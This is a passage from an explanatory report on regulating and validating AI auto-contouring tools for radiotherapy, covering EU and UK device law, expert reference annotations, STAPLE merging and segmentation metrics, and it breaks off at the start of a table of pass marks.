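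The amendments also make some bias tests easier to do lawfully. A manufacturer may exceptionally process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, if it cannot find and correct a bias using other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once the bias has been corrected.

### The new dates

The amending regulation delayed the application of the high-risk rules to medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, because technical standards and the national authorities needed to run the system were not ready in time. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's account of the negotiations, reports that the Commission had wanted the start date to depend on a later decision that the standards were ready. Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, preferred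 fixed dates.

| Date | What happens for AI medical devices |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation enters into force |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission acts limiting duties that product laws already cover |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
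| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin to apply |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for systems intended for use by public authorities, including older ones |

Older products are exempt from the AI Act's high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. For example, a company that lawfully sells the first copy of a contouring tool in 2027 can keep selling that model after August 2028 without meeting those rules. After a significant design change, the tool needs a conformity assessment that covers the Act. The regulation does not specify how much retraining counts as significant, so a company might have to give up the exemption to improve its rectum model for men with gel.

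The 2030 deadline could end the grace period early for many hospitals, because it applies even to unchanged systems that public authorities are meant to use. It is unclear whether a publicly run hospital counts as a public authority. Manufacturers that sell to such hospitals would be safer assuming that it does.

### Whether devices need both laws

The medical device industry wanted to avoid this arrangement. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Its developer must already demonstrate clinical validity and monitor safety under the MDR, and the trade association argues that a separate pathway for the AI part would repeat this work without adding any meaningful check for patients. It also argues that the AI's risk can't be separated from the device's. It therefore wanted the MDR moved to Section B of Annex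 I, where most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly.

The pathway is not entirely separate, because under the amended Act the manufacturer follows the MDR's assessment procedure, which includes the AI requirements. During the transition, a notified body with the necessary competence can assess both the MDR and AI requirements. The manufacturer can also add the AI Act's quality procedures to its existing system. However, it still has to interpret two sets of requirements and document its compliance with both, so the association's complaint about duplicated work is still partly justified.

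In the recitals to the amending regulation, the European Union argues for keeping both laws because the AI Act addresses risks specific to AI, including bias, unpredictable behaviour and a lack of transparency. A good notified body could investigate all of these under the MDR's general safety requirements. But the MDR has no detailed rules on representative training data, and it doesn't give hospitals the AI Act's duties on logs and oversight. For a contouring tool, these are the most useful things the AI Act adds. The case for also applying its rules on quality systems and general risk management is much weaker, because the MDR already covers both.

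Legislators have already given the Commission the power to limit AI Act duties where the MDR gives equivalent or higher protection, provided that overall protection doesn't fall. If the Commission used this power well, it could remove duplicated paperwork and leave the data rules in place. Until it acts, manufacturers have to plan for duties under both laws.

In December 2025 the Commission made a separate proposal that would go much further. It would revise the MDR and the IVDR, the regulation on laboratory tests, to reduce burdens on manufacturers (European Parliament, 2025). According to Taylor Wessing, the device rules would become the main framework and the AI Act would apply only to a limited extent. The proposal would also change some classification rules, including those for software, and put some products in lower classes. It came without an impact assessment because the key features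 of the existing legislation would remain unchanged, according to the Council of the European Union (2026). This is a weak justification, since the proposal would remove most of the AI Act's direct effect on devices.

Parliament had tried to make the move sooner. On 26 March 2026, it voted by a large majority to transfer both device regulations to Section B, according to Medical Device Network. The Council wanted to keep the requirements in parallel, and MedTech Europe acknowledges that the Council prevailed. Legislators moved only machinery in the final text and required the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules. The industry then turned to the MDR revision.

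In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, a September 2026 press release, the TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing organisations, warned that medical devices could be removed from the AI Act alongside that revision. On 3 December 2026, Parliament's public health committee approved a text that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband responded the same day that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Some of the TÜV-Verband's members earn money from such checks and MedTech Europe's members pay for them, so neither association is neutral.

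The committee's vote does not change the law, because Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text. Until one takes effect, AI devices that need a notified body remain in the high-risk regime, which applies to them from 2 August 2028.

### CE and UKCA marks in the United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices in the UK. In Great Britain, a contouring tool can carry either a CE mark or a UKCA mark. The UKCA mark shows conformity with the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on the EU directives that the MDR replaced. For devices above the lowest class, a UK approved body assesses conformity, as a notified body does in the EU. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules, so a UKCA mark alone is not enough there.

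Until 30 June 2030, Great Britain accepts devices that comply with the MDR. In July 2025 the MHRA announced that it would consult on accepting them indefinitely. A manufacturer with a CE mark therefore has little reason to pay for a second assessment, but it must still register the device with the MHRA and, if it is based outside the UK, appoint a UK representative.

The older British classification rules have no equivalent of Rule 11 and leave much software in class I, where manufacturers declare conformity themselves. The same diagnostic measurement tool could therefore need a notified body's assessment for its CE mark but no outside assessment for its UKCA mark. The government has planned since 2022 to put more software into higher classes, which would close much of this gap.

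New rules on monitoring devices after sale took effect in Great Britain in June 2025 and apply to both CE-marked and UKCA-marked products. A corresponding overhaul of the rules for entering the market had not taken effect by early 2026. The MHRA has also run AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators use real products to work through difficult questions. In September 2025 it set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on a new framework, which it planned to publish in 2026.

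The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, but British hospitals will still buy many tools designed to comply with it, because companies rarely maintain a separate model for the UK. But if the EU moved some software into a lower class, those products could reach Great Britain with a CE mark that no notified body had checked. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* informs Parliament of the proposed MDR revision, including the change to the AI Act's list of product laws.

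### Tools that hospitals build or download

A hospital with skilled physicists can train its own contouring model, and sometimes it has good reasons to do so. Commercial tools may perform poorly on children, for instance, or lack a structure that a local protocol requires. Article 5(5) of the MDR allows a health institution to make and use its own device without a CE mark or a notified body, under several conditions:

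- The hospital doesn't transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.
- It develops and uses the device under an appropriate quality management system.
- It documents why no equivalent device on the market can meet the specific needs of the target patients at the appropriate level of performance.
- It keeps records of the design, manufacture and performance of the device, and gives information to the authorities on request.
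- It publishes a declaration identifying the device and confirming that it meets the MDR's general safety and performance requirements, with reasons for any that it doesn't fully meet.
- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects problems.

The condition about equivalent devices is a serious obstacle for contouring because so many products already outline common organs. A hospital could justify a model for children with unusual anatomy if commercial tools failed on such cases in its own tests. A model for the ordinary adult bladder would be hard to justify, and saving on licence fees is not one of the grounds in Article 5(5). The justification can also expire when a company releases a suitable product.

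An in-house tool that meets these conditions doesn't need a notified body, so it appears to fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category. But a bad contour is equally dangerous to the patient whoever made the software. Under the exemption, safety therefore depends heavily on the hospital's own testing, and the people who built the model may also judge whether it is good enough.

Great Britain has looser conditions than the EU. The 2002 regulations generally don't apply if a hospital makes a device and uses it only on its own patients within the same legal entity, because the hospital hasn't placed the device on the market. The hospital doesn't have to show that commercial products are inadequate. If an NHS trust gives its model to a neighbouring trust, it is supplying a separate legal entity, and the model may need a UKCA or CE mark. The trust's duties under IR(ME)R still apply to the radiation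 treatment, and in England NHS standards on clinical risk management require a documented safety case for health software. The government has proposed conditions closer to the EU's. Hospitals in Northern Ireland already have to meet Article 5(5).

The same questions apply to open-source software, which comes with less documentation. TotalSegmentator, a free program that outlines more than 100 structures on CT scans, carries a notice that it is not a medical device and is not intended for clinical use. An open-source licence lets a hospital copy and modify the code, but it doesn't give the program a medical purpose or provide evidence that it is safe. If the hospital uses the program to plan treatment, it takes on the role of manufacturer. In the EU, it must then meet the conditions of Article 5(5), including the safety requirements, even though it may never have seen the scans and annotations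 used to train the model.

A company that builds a commercial product from free components faces a similar problem. The AI Act requires most suppliers for a high-risk AI system to agree in writing with its manufacturer on what information and technical help they will provide. It exempts those who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. Researchers therefore do not have to support every product based on their code, but the company has to reconstruct missing evidence itself or retrain the model on scans it can document.

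### The international baseline

These systems differ in who checks a tool and how much the public can see, but their regulators have agreed on basic practices for development and testing. In January 2025 the IMDRF, whose members include the European Union, published ten principles that cover a device from the definition of its purpose to the monitoring of deployed models. They build on a set that the FDA, the MHRA and Health Canada published in 2021.

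Several apply directly to contouring. Developers should understand the intended use and involve people with the relevant clinical and technical expertise, which would include those who plan and deliver radiotherapy. They should keep training data independent of test data, so that scans from one patient don't appear in both. Patients in the clinical evaluation should represent those the tool is meant for, and testing should reproduce clinically relevant conditions. Users should receive clear information about the tool's limits, and developers should manage the risks of retraining.

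A manufacturer can use the principles to plan one body of evidence for all three markets, but it cannot be certified as complying with them or use them in place of local requirements. They do not specify a minimum number of scans or an acceptable Dice coefficient. They call for a reference standard that is fit for purpose, which for a contouring tool usually means contours drawn by experts. The manufacturer must justify its choice of experts and how it handled disagreements between them.

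## Producing the expert reference annotations

Developers cannot remove a patient's rectum to check its outline on a scan, and an organ that a surgeon had removed would no longer have the same shape. A target volume is even harder to verify, because it often includes tissue where the oncologist suspects cancer cells too few to show up on any image. Developers therefore ask experts to draw the structure and treat the result as the truth. The Royal College of Radiologists warns that manual contours are only ever a surrogate for ground truth. The FDA defines a "reference standard" in its draft guidance as the best available representative truth.

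An accuracy score therefore measures agreement with particular people who followed a particular procedure, and a different panel can change the conclusion. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, showed this with knee X-rays, although the task was classification rather than segmentation. They asked 51 school students to judge 50 images for osteoarthritis, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect AI. Measured against the labels in a public dataset, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the AI's help. A new panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded the same images and left 23 as indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant.

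The AI had been trained on labels from the same dataset. Where those labels were wrong, it could repeat the error, and a student who followed it would be marked correct. The evidence for this explanation is limited because, with only 27 images, any effect is harder to detect, and the panel members often disagreed. Baltay and colleagues therefore present their standard as a competing one and do not claim that it is better.

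### How much experts disagree

*Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software* (Darby, Kilgour and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 studies in which several people contoured the same scans. Two of those studies provide examples of an organ that is easy to contour, an organ that is hard to contour and a tumour.

| Structure | Experts | Patients | Mean Dice between experts, drawn by hand | Mean Dice after editing an auto-contour |
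|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney | 12 oncologists | 10 children | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Pancreas | 12 oncologists | The same 10 children | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Tumour of the nasopharynx | 8 oncologists | 20 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The kidney has a clear edge against the fat around it, while the pancreas is hard to tell from the neighbouring bowel. The pancreas scores also had a standard deviation of 0.23, so some contours must have overlapped far less than average. Targets that depend on clinical judgement can also vary widely in size. In *Inter-observer variability of clinical target volume delineation in radiotherapy treatment*, 18 oncologists outlined targets for two patients with pancreatic cancer. The volume of the target they agreed on better had a standard deviation of 29% of the mean in one patient and 20% in the other.

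A tool's score needs to be read against these figures. A Dice coefficient of 0.80 against one expert would be poor for a kidney, but for a pancreas it would be higher than the agreement between these oncologists. The Royal College of Radiologists therefore cites earlier advice to judge auto-contours against the usual variation between observers and between one observer's repeated contours of the same scan.

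Some disagreement between experts is random, but much of it comes from their individual drawing habits. Suinesiaputra, Bluemke and colleagues (2015), in *Quantification of LV function and mass by cardiovascular magnetic resonance*, sent heart MRI scans of 15 people to expert readers at seven laboratories. Each reader was consistent from case to case, but some always drew the left ventricle larger than others. The typical difference between one reader's ejection fractions and everyone else's was 4.6 to 7.5 percentage points, enough to move a patient across the 35% threshold for a defibrillator. A tool trained on one laboratory's contours could look excellent when tested against them but biased when tested against another laboratory's.

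### Choosing the guideline

The developer can remove some of this disagreement by choosing a written guideline that defines where each structure begins and ends before anyone starts drawing. Many companies use the guidelines of the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group (RTOG), an American trials group that is now part of NRG Oncology. The Danish head and neck cancer group, DAHANCA, publishes others. The choice of guideline can also determine which models a developer builds. Radformation's AutoContour, for example, has one pair of femur models called "Femur" and another called "Femur_RTOG". A model tested against the wrong definition would score lower even if it worked as its developer intended.

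Guidelines leave some decisions open. The seven heart laboratories all followed the same society's guidelines, which allow readers to count the papillary muscles (small muscles inside the ventricle) either as muscle or as part of the blood-filled space. Suinesiaputra and colleagues had to settle that point separately, and the readers still differed in where they placed the edge. In a radiotherapy study, *3D Variation in delineation of head and neck organs at risk* (Brouwer, Steenbakkers and colleagues, 2012), five experienced oncologists applied guidelines to 12 scans, and their outlines still varied. *RIDGE* (2024), a reporting checklist for medical segmentation models, recommends that where a boundary is ambiguous, developers justify the rule they chose and explain how it might affect the results.

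A guideline also helps only if people follow it. Van der Veen, Gulyban and colleagues (2021), in *Interobserver variability in organ at risk delineation in head and neck cancer*, invited oncologists from every Belgian radiotherapy centre to contour five cases after international guidelines had appeared. They reversed the usual test by comparing the oncologists' contours against a reference produced by an AI tool trained on those guidelines. This is a reasonable way to study departures from the guidelines, but it would be circular as a test of the tool.

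### How many annotators, and who

With only one annotator, a developer cannot separate the tool's errors from that person's habits. A second annotator shows where experts disagree, and a third can break ties. Further annotators mainly reduce random error. If each person places a boundary with an independent random error of 3 millimetres, the average of four people's boundaries has an error of 1.5 millimetres, and the average of nine has an error of 1 millimetre. Adding annotators does not reduce an error they all share, such as drawing the boundary 2 millimetres too far out.

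In *E pluribus unum*, Lin, Wahid and colleagues (2023) measured both effects. Through an online contest, 221 people contoured at least one of five single-patient cases. These "non-experts" were mostly practising radiation oncologists without a special reputation in the disease concerned. Between 4 and 15 recognised experts also contoured each case. The researchers merged the contours of randomly chosen non-experts and compared the result with the merged expert contour. For most structures, merging two to five non-expert contours was enough to match the merged expert contour as closely as individual experts matched each other. For the high-risk target in the head and neck case, merging all the non-expert contours did not achieve this, because the result covered a larger area than the experts' merged contour.

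Three annotators are therefore a defensible panel for most organs, provided that they don't share the same annotation habits. People from one department often do, so it is better to choose annotators from different hospitals. Having three people annotate 50 scans takes as much work as having one person annotate 150. As a compromise, a developer can have one annotator cover the full test set and several annotate a random part of it, which gives an estimate of disagreement without tripling the work.

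The annotators needn't all be doctors. In *The emerging role of radiation therapists*, a specialist radiation therapist and three oncologists contoured nine structures on ten breast cancer scans. The therapist and the junior oncologist agreed most closely, with a mean Dice coefficient of 0.82, compared with 0.80 for the senior and junior oncologists. However, those two oncologists had taught the therapist to contour, which weakens this evidence. The group as a whole reached only 0.34 for the left anterior descending artery, a narrow vessel on the surface of the heart, so a medical degree did not ensure agreement on its boundary.

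For organs with visible edges and a clear guideline, an annotator's training and experience with the structure matter more than their profession. *Clinical evaluation of three deep learning contouring models*, from September 2026, treats a dosimetrist (someone who prepares radiotherapy plans) with 14 years' experience as an expert observer. For a target volume, however, at least one annotator should be a physician who treats that disease, because where to draw the volume depends on how the cancer spreads, on biopsy results and on what the oncologist found when examining the patient.

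A physician's contour is one expert's opinion. In *Clinical acceptability of automatically generated lymph node levels*, physicians compared manual and AI contours of lymph node regions in the neck without knowing which was which. When the manual contour was their own, they preferred it only 18% of the time. A Dice score against the manual contours would have counted every difference as the software's error.

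### Drawing separately and settling disagreements

Annotators can each draw the structure alone or agree on one contour together. The FDA draft recommends independent assessments, made without knowledge of the other annotators' decisions. When annotators work together, a senior colleague's first sketch can steer the group, and nobody can measure afterwards how far the members would have differed. The advantage of joint work is that it pools knowledge no single annotator has. *Multidisciplinary Consensus Prostate Contours on Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes a reference set for testing AI tools, built on agreement between specialties. The top and bottom of the prostate remained the most uncertain parts, so the researchers also scored each tool with the top two and bottom two slices left out.

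A developer can get most of both benefits by having the annotators draw separately, recording the disagreement, and only then bringing them together. That last step is adjudication, and it needs a rule written in advance. The studies in Darby and colleagues' review used several:

- Three senior oncologists drew the target without seeing each other's work, and a majority vote decided each part.
- Eight observers outlined a breast, and the reference kept the voxels that at least five of them had included.
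- One oncologist drew the contour and a panel of three others finalised it.
- A senior oncologist drew the bladder target and a physicist reviewed it.

The last two methods are cheaper, but reviewers start from a finished contour and may accept a boundary they would have drawn differently.

Baltay and colleagues' panel had no fixed rule for settling disagreements. When all three readers' grades fell on the same side of the threshold between healthy and diseased, the knee was classified automatically. The readers discussed the rest at a meeting, and two images with identical sets of initial grades could receive different final grades. The panel could at least call an image indeterminate, an option contouring panels rarely have because each voxel must be marked as inside or outside the structure.

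### Weighting the annotators with STAPLE

Software can also do the merging. A majority vote counts every annotator equally. The most widely used alternative, STAPLE (Simultaneous Truth and Performance Level Estimation), gives more weight to annotators who appear more reliable. Eight of the 25 studies in the review used it. It works in a loop:

1. The program starts with a provisional contour, such as the majority vote.
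2. It scores each annotator against that contour. Sensitivity is the share of voxels inside the contour that the annotator also marked. Specificity is the share of voxels outside it that the annotator also left unmarked.
3. It uses these scores to recalculate the probability that each voxel belongs to the structure, which produces a new provisional contour.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle, then keeps the voxels above a chosen probability, often 50%.

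*When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (He, 2026) gives the formula behind step 3. The program takes the starting odds that a voxel belongs to the structure and adjusts them for each annotator, using that annotator's sensitivity (s) and specificity (t). It multiplies the odds by s/(1 − t) if the annotator marked the voxel, and by (1 − s)/t if they didn't.

Suppose Anna marks a voxel as rectum, while Ben and Carl leave it out. STAPLE has estimated Anna's sensitivity and specificity at 0.95 each and Ben's and Carl's at 0.70, and the starting odds that the voxel is rectum are even. Anna's vote multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Ben's and Carl's votes each multiply them by 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The final odds are about 3.5 to 1, a probability of 78%, so STAPLE includes a voxel that a majority vote would exclude.

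STAPLE estimates reliability entirely from the annotators' agreement with one another. Suppose that Ben and Carl trained in the same department and both end the rectum two slices too low, while Anna correctly continues. Because Ben and Carl match, STAPLE might give them 0.95 for both sensitivity and specificity, and rate Anna, the only correct annotator, as the least reliable, with 0.95 for sensitivity but only 0.80 for specificity. For a voxel in the missing slices, the odds of being rectum are then (0.05/0.95) × (0.05/0.95) × (0.95/0.20), which gives a probability of about 1%, so STAPLE leaves out real rectum with near certainty.

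The formula assumes that annotators err independently, which is not the case here. A majority vote would have made the same mistake, though without the misleading confidence. Xing, Prince and Landman (2016), in *Investigation of Bias in Continuous Medical Image Label Fusion*, found that a version of STAPLE for continuous values has a related limit, because its standard solution leaves the annotators' bias indeterminate. A developer who suspects that annotators share a habit needs outside information, such as another hospital's annotators or a different type of scan.

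He also questions whether the weighting achieves much. In simulations with a known truth, STAPLE's result with seven or more annotators was almost identical to that of a simple vote requiring agreement from about a third of the annotators instead of half. STAPLE failed seriously on small structures. When the structure filled 5% of the image, its Dice coefficient against the truth was 0.28, compared with 0.84 for majority voting. He recommends majority voting for panels of up to ten annotators.

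Results on real scans are more favourable to STAPLE. Suinesiaputra and colleagues used it to merge their seven readers' contours, and an independent reader found the result acceptable in all 15 cases. At the tip of one heart, it gave a plausible outline where voting did not. But looking plausible is a weaker test than matching a known truth, and most validation panels have far fewer than seven readers. For three annotators, a majority vote is easier to explain to a regulator and avoids the failures that He describes.

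### What merging loses

A merged contour does not show how many experts agreed on each voxel. A voxel that two of three annotators marked gets the same label as one that all three marked. If a tool's output matches the third annotator's on the disputed voxel, it loses as much score as if it had differed from all three.

The merged contour may also differ from what every expert would have drawn. Suppose three oncologists agree on the core of a target, and each adds a different doubtful patch beside it. A majority vote drops all three patches, so the reference is smaller than the area any of them would have treated. Suinesiaputra and colleagues note that their consensus does not reflect the practice of any particular laboratory.

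Developers should therefore keep each expert's contours. They can then report the tool's score against the merged version, and also compare the tool with each expert and the experts with each other.

### References that start from the tool's own output

Correcting the tool's contour is faster for an expert than drawing one from scratch, and is often sensible when preparing training data. Using the corrected contour as the test reference, however, inflates the tool's score.

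Suppose the tool marks 100 voxels, and an expert who draws independently also marks 100. If 85 are in both sets, the Dice coefficient is 0.85. Now suppose the same expert starts from the tool's contour, corrects the most obvious error by removing five voxels and adding five others, and accepts the rest as close enough. The reference now shares 95 of its 100 voxels with the tool's contour, so the Dice coefficient is 0.95, although the tool's output is the same.

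In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*, four oncologists edited a model's contours of the prostate target and rectum. The edited contours had median Dice coefficients of 0.97 to 0.99 against the model's originals. The scores may be this high because the model was very good, as the researchers believe, or because the oncologists left small errors uncorrected. A reference made by editing the model's output cannot be used to determine which explanation is right.

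Editing an auto-contour can greatly increase agreement between clinicians. One study in Darby and colleagues' review involved seven patients and seven centres. Agreement on the left brachial plexus, a bundle of nerves near the shoulder, was 0.33 when clinicians drew it by hand and 0.89 when they edited an auto-contour. Some of that gain may be genuine, because the software could have shown them where to find a structure that is hard to see, but much of it probably arose because everyone started from the same lines. Darby and colleagues caution that closer agreement may still reflect systematic errors, and only one of the 25 studies they reviewed explicitly assessed automation bias.

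In one small study, however, editing automatic contours did no detectable harm to clinical quality. Casati, Piffer and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool*, had four oncologists judge edited and manual contours of the male pelvis. In 96 comparisons, they accepted the edited contour but not the manual one eight times, and the reverse four times, a difference that chance could easily explain. Editing can still distort a validation score, because two contours can both be fit for treatment and differ by several Dice points.

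It is safest if annotators of test scans never see the output of the tool under test. Starting from a rival product's output is also worse than starting from an unannotated scan, since two models trained on similar data may make similar errors. RIDGE asks developers to report whether annotators drew contours by hand or edited an algorithm's rough contours.

### What manufacturers disclose

Two clearance summaries from spring 2023, both for products that outline organs for radiotherapy, show how much of this is made public. One covers version 3 of AutoContour (FDA, 2023). The other covers GE's Auto Segmentation, and its full text appears in Innolitics' *Auto Segmentation*, a page in a database of FDA clearances. The FDA's draft guidance came out almost two years later, so neither company could have followed it, but the guidance is a useful list of what a reader would want to know.

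| FDA draft recommendation | AutoContour V3 | GE Auto Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol or instructions for annotators | NRG/RTOG guidelines "as appropriate" | RTOG and DAHANCA guidelines |
| Number and qualifications | Two radiotherapy physicists and one dosimetrist | Three "qualified radiotherapy practitioners", professions not given |
| Independent assessment by each annotator | Not stated | Practitioners described as "independent" |
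| Method of settling disagreements | Not stated | Not stated |
| Blinding protocol | Contours drawn manually; blinding not stated | Contours drawn manually; blinding not stated |
| Variability between or within annotators | Not reported | Not reported |

Both companies used three people and manual contours, which is reasonable for most organs. But neither explains whether all three drew every scan or divided the scans between them. If they divided them, each reference reflects one person's judgement and habits, with no check from the other two. GE calls its practitioners "independent", which could mean that they worked separately or that they had no ties to the company. The complete submissions, which the FDA's reviewers saw, may answer these questions.

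AutoContour's panel included no physician. This is a minor concern for organs such as the bladder or the spleen. It matters much more for the lymph node regions the product outlines in the neck, armpit and pelvis, because oncologists often include them in the target. Radformation later had outside clinical experts rate the software's contours, which gave a useful second opinion, but those experts did not draw the reference.

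The outside ratings replaced a test of variability within observers that the company had run for version 2. Radformation argued that the ratings better measured how useful the contours were in an unbiased clinical setting. That may well be true, but they don't measure how consistently people draw the same organ. For the sigmoid colon, AutoContour's mean Dice coefficient in the first round of testing was 0.66. Without knowing how well the three annotators agreed on that organ, a hospital can't tell whether the model is weak or experts disagree about the boundary.

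## Measuring agreement and setting a pass mark

Once a reference annotation exists, the developer has to choose a measure of agreement and a pass mark, also called an acceptance criterion. Both choices can affect whether a tool passes. A contour can score 0.998 on the most common measure and still contain an error that would injure a patient. In four US clearance files, the pass mark for the pituitary, a small gland, ranges from 0.41 to 0.78.

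### Overlap

The most common measure is the Dice coefficient. If A is the tool's segmentation, B is the reference and V stands for volume, then

Dice = 2 × V(A ∩ B) / (V(A) + V(B))

where A ∩ B is the part that both include.

Suppose the structure is a cube 4 voxels wide, and the tool draws it with the right size and shape but one voxel too far to the left. The true and drawn cubes each have 64 voxels and share 48, so the Dice coefficient is 96/128, or 0.75. The same one-voxel error on a cube 40 voxels wide gives 0.975. In general, shifting a cube of width w sideways by a distance s gives a Dice coefficient of 1 − s/w.

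Dice therefore reflects the error relative to the size of the structure, while a radiotherapy plan depends on the error in millimetres. Shifting a cube 5 millimetres wide by 1 millimetre gives a score of 0.80, and so does shifting a cube 80 millimetres wide, roughly the size of a full bladder, by 16 millimetres. Dice also does not depend on where the disagreement lies. Fifty missing voxels on the side of the rectum facing the prostate lower the score as much as fifty on the far side.

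### Distance between surfaces

Other measures compare the surfaces of the two segmentations. For each point on one surface, a program finds the shortest distance to the other surface, then repeats this in the opposite direction. Developers summarise the distances in several ways:

- The Hausdorff distance is the longest of them: H = max(longest distance from A's surface to B's, longest distance from B's surface to A's). It describes only the worst point, so a single stray voxel and a whole displaced wall can give the same figure.
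- The 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance (HD95) leaves out the farthest 5% of points and takes the longest distance among the rest. One odd voxel can't dominate it, but any error confined to that 5% disappears. Some programs take the percentile separately in each direction and others pool the distances, so figures from different programs may not be comparable.
- The average symmetric surface distance (ASSD) is the mean of all the distances in both directions. A large local error fades into a long stretch of good agreement.
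- Surface Dice is the share of the two surfaces that lies within a chosen tolerance of the other: (area of A's surface within the tolerance + area of B's surface within it) / (total area of both surfaces). With a tolerance of 3 millimetres, an error of 4 millimetres counts the same as one of 40, and an error of 2 millimetres doesn't count at all.
- Added path length is the total length of the reference outline, summed over the slices, that the tool's outline does not follow. It estimates how much line an editor would have to draw. It leaves out anything the editor only has to delete, and doesn't distinguish a near miss from a distant one.

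The stray 0.7-cubic-centimetre piece of target in the accident that ASN described is a good test of these measures. Suppose the true target is a sphere of 200 cubic centimetres, and a tool draws it perfectly but adds a round stray piece of that size 100 millimetres away. The table compares this with a tool that adds no stray piece but draws the sphere 2 millimetres too large in every direction.

| Measure | Perfect outline plus a stray piece | Outline 2 mm too wide |
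|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.998 | 0.92 |
| Hausdorff distance | More than 100 mm | 2 mm |
| HD95 (larger of the two directions) | 0 mm | 2 mm |
| ASSD | About 1.2 mm | 2 mm |
| Surface Dice, 3 mm tolerance | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Added path length | 0 | The entire outline |

The contour with the stray piece scores better on four of the six measures. Its HD95 score is perfect because the stray piece makes up only about 2% of the tool's surface. Only the plain Hausdorff distance clearly reveals the error, and developers often avoid it because it is so sensitive to stray voxels. Counting disconnected pieces would also reveal the error.

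### Matching the measure to the task

Every measure misses some kinds of error, so a developer who chooses one after seeing the results can pick the most flattering. *Metrics reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) provides a framework for choosing beforehand. Developers first write a "problem fingerprint", which describes features such as the size, number and shape of the structures and the quality of the reference annotations. They then use this description to choose suitable measures by following the framework. For most segmentation tasks, it pairs an overlap measure with a boundary measure.

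Applied to the tools in this field, this approach gives different answers for different structures:

- For a bladder or liver in radiotherapy, Dice and surface Dice complement each other. The usual distance between experts' outlines is a sensible tolerance, since smaller differences may reflect the annotators more than the tool.
- A cochlea or optic chiasm may be only a few voxels across, so Dice swings widely on tiny errors and distances deserve more weight.
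- For a long, thin structure such as a coronary artery, centreline Dice checks whether each segmentation contains the other's central line. A gap in the vessel then lowers the score noticeably, even if few voxels are missing.
- Brain metastases are separate objects, so the developer should count how many the tool found and how many it invented, then score the outlines one by one. Suppose a patient has one metastasis of 10 millilitres and five of 0.1 millilitres. A tool that outlines only the large one, perfectly, has an overall Dice coefficient of 0.98 although it missed five out of six.
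- For a tool that reports ejection fraction, the main result is the error in percentage points. A boundary measure is still useful, because two wrong volumes can produce the right ratio.

Added path length is a suitable measure for claims about editing, and it has already appeared in US submissions. According to Innolitics' *Contour ProtégéAI*, the software company MIM tested its contouring product using Dice, a mean surface distance and cumulative added path length.

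### How well scores track editing and judgement

Vaassen, Hazelaar and colleagues (2020) tested several measures against a stopwatch in *Evaluation of measures for assessing time-saving*. Clinicians corrected atlas and deep-learning contours for 20 lung cancer patients, and the researchers calculated how strongly each score correlated with the correction time. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Added path length did best at 0.87, followed by surface Dice at −0.69 and the Hausdorff distance at 0.64. Dice reached only −0.32. (Dice and surface Dice have negative signs because better contours take less time to correct.)

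The ranking changed when the researchers correlated the measures with the percentage of time saved compared with drawing by hand. Added path length had a correlation of only −0.38, against 0.57 for surface Dice. A long organ takes a long time both to draw and to correct, which probably explains part of the difference. The study covered only 20 patients and one type of cancer, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But Dice was a weak guide to correction time, and a company that advertises saved time should not rely on it.

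Dice scores do not reliably predict clinicians' opinions either. Outside experts rated the contours from version 3 of Radformation's AutoContour from 1 (redraw completely) to 5 (no edits needed), and the summary published by the FDA lists their average ratings beside the Dice scores. The macula, a tiny spot on the retina, had a mean Dice score of 0.70 on the left and 0.72 on the right, but a rating of 5.0 on both sides. The lymph nodes of the groin had a Dice score of about 0.90 but a rating of 4.1. The duodenum and pancreas had almost the same Dice score, at 0.72 and 0.71, but ratings of 4.8 and 4.1.

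For the eighth thoracic vertebra, the mean Dice coefficient was 0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.33, which is so large that some contours must have overlapped very little with the reference. Yet the experts' average rating was still 4.7. The software may have outlined a neighbouring vertebra neatly but given it the wrong number, and the experts may have rated only the outline. If so, the labelling error lowered the Dice coefficient without affecting the ratings.

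In other cases, clinicians' ratings and geometric scores agree. The clearance summary for Limbus Contour, published by the FDA (2024), cites a study at two Canadian hospitals. Clinicians reported that most organ contours needed little editing, and these contours also had a mean Dice coefficient of at least 0.90 and an HD95 of 2 millimetres or less. But clinicians returned surveys for only 32% of cases, and the geometric scores would have been inflated if the final contours were edited versions of the tool's output. A validation study needs both ratings and geometric scores because each can reveal errors that the other misses.

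### Four sources of pass marks

The Royal College of Radiologists found no agreed threshold for clinical acceptability. In the United States, manufacturers have therefore proposed their own, and four of them set very different pass marks for the pituitary gland.

| Product | Source of the mark | Pass mark (Dice) | What must reach it | Mean Dice achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
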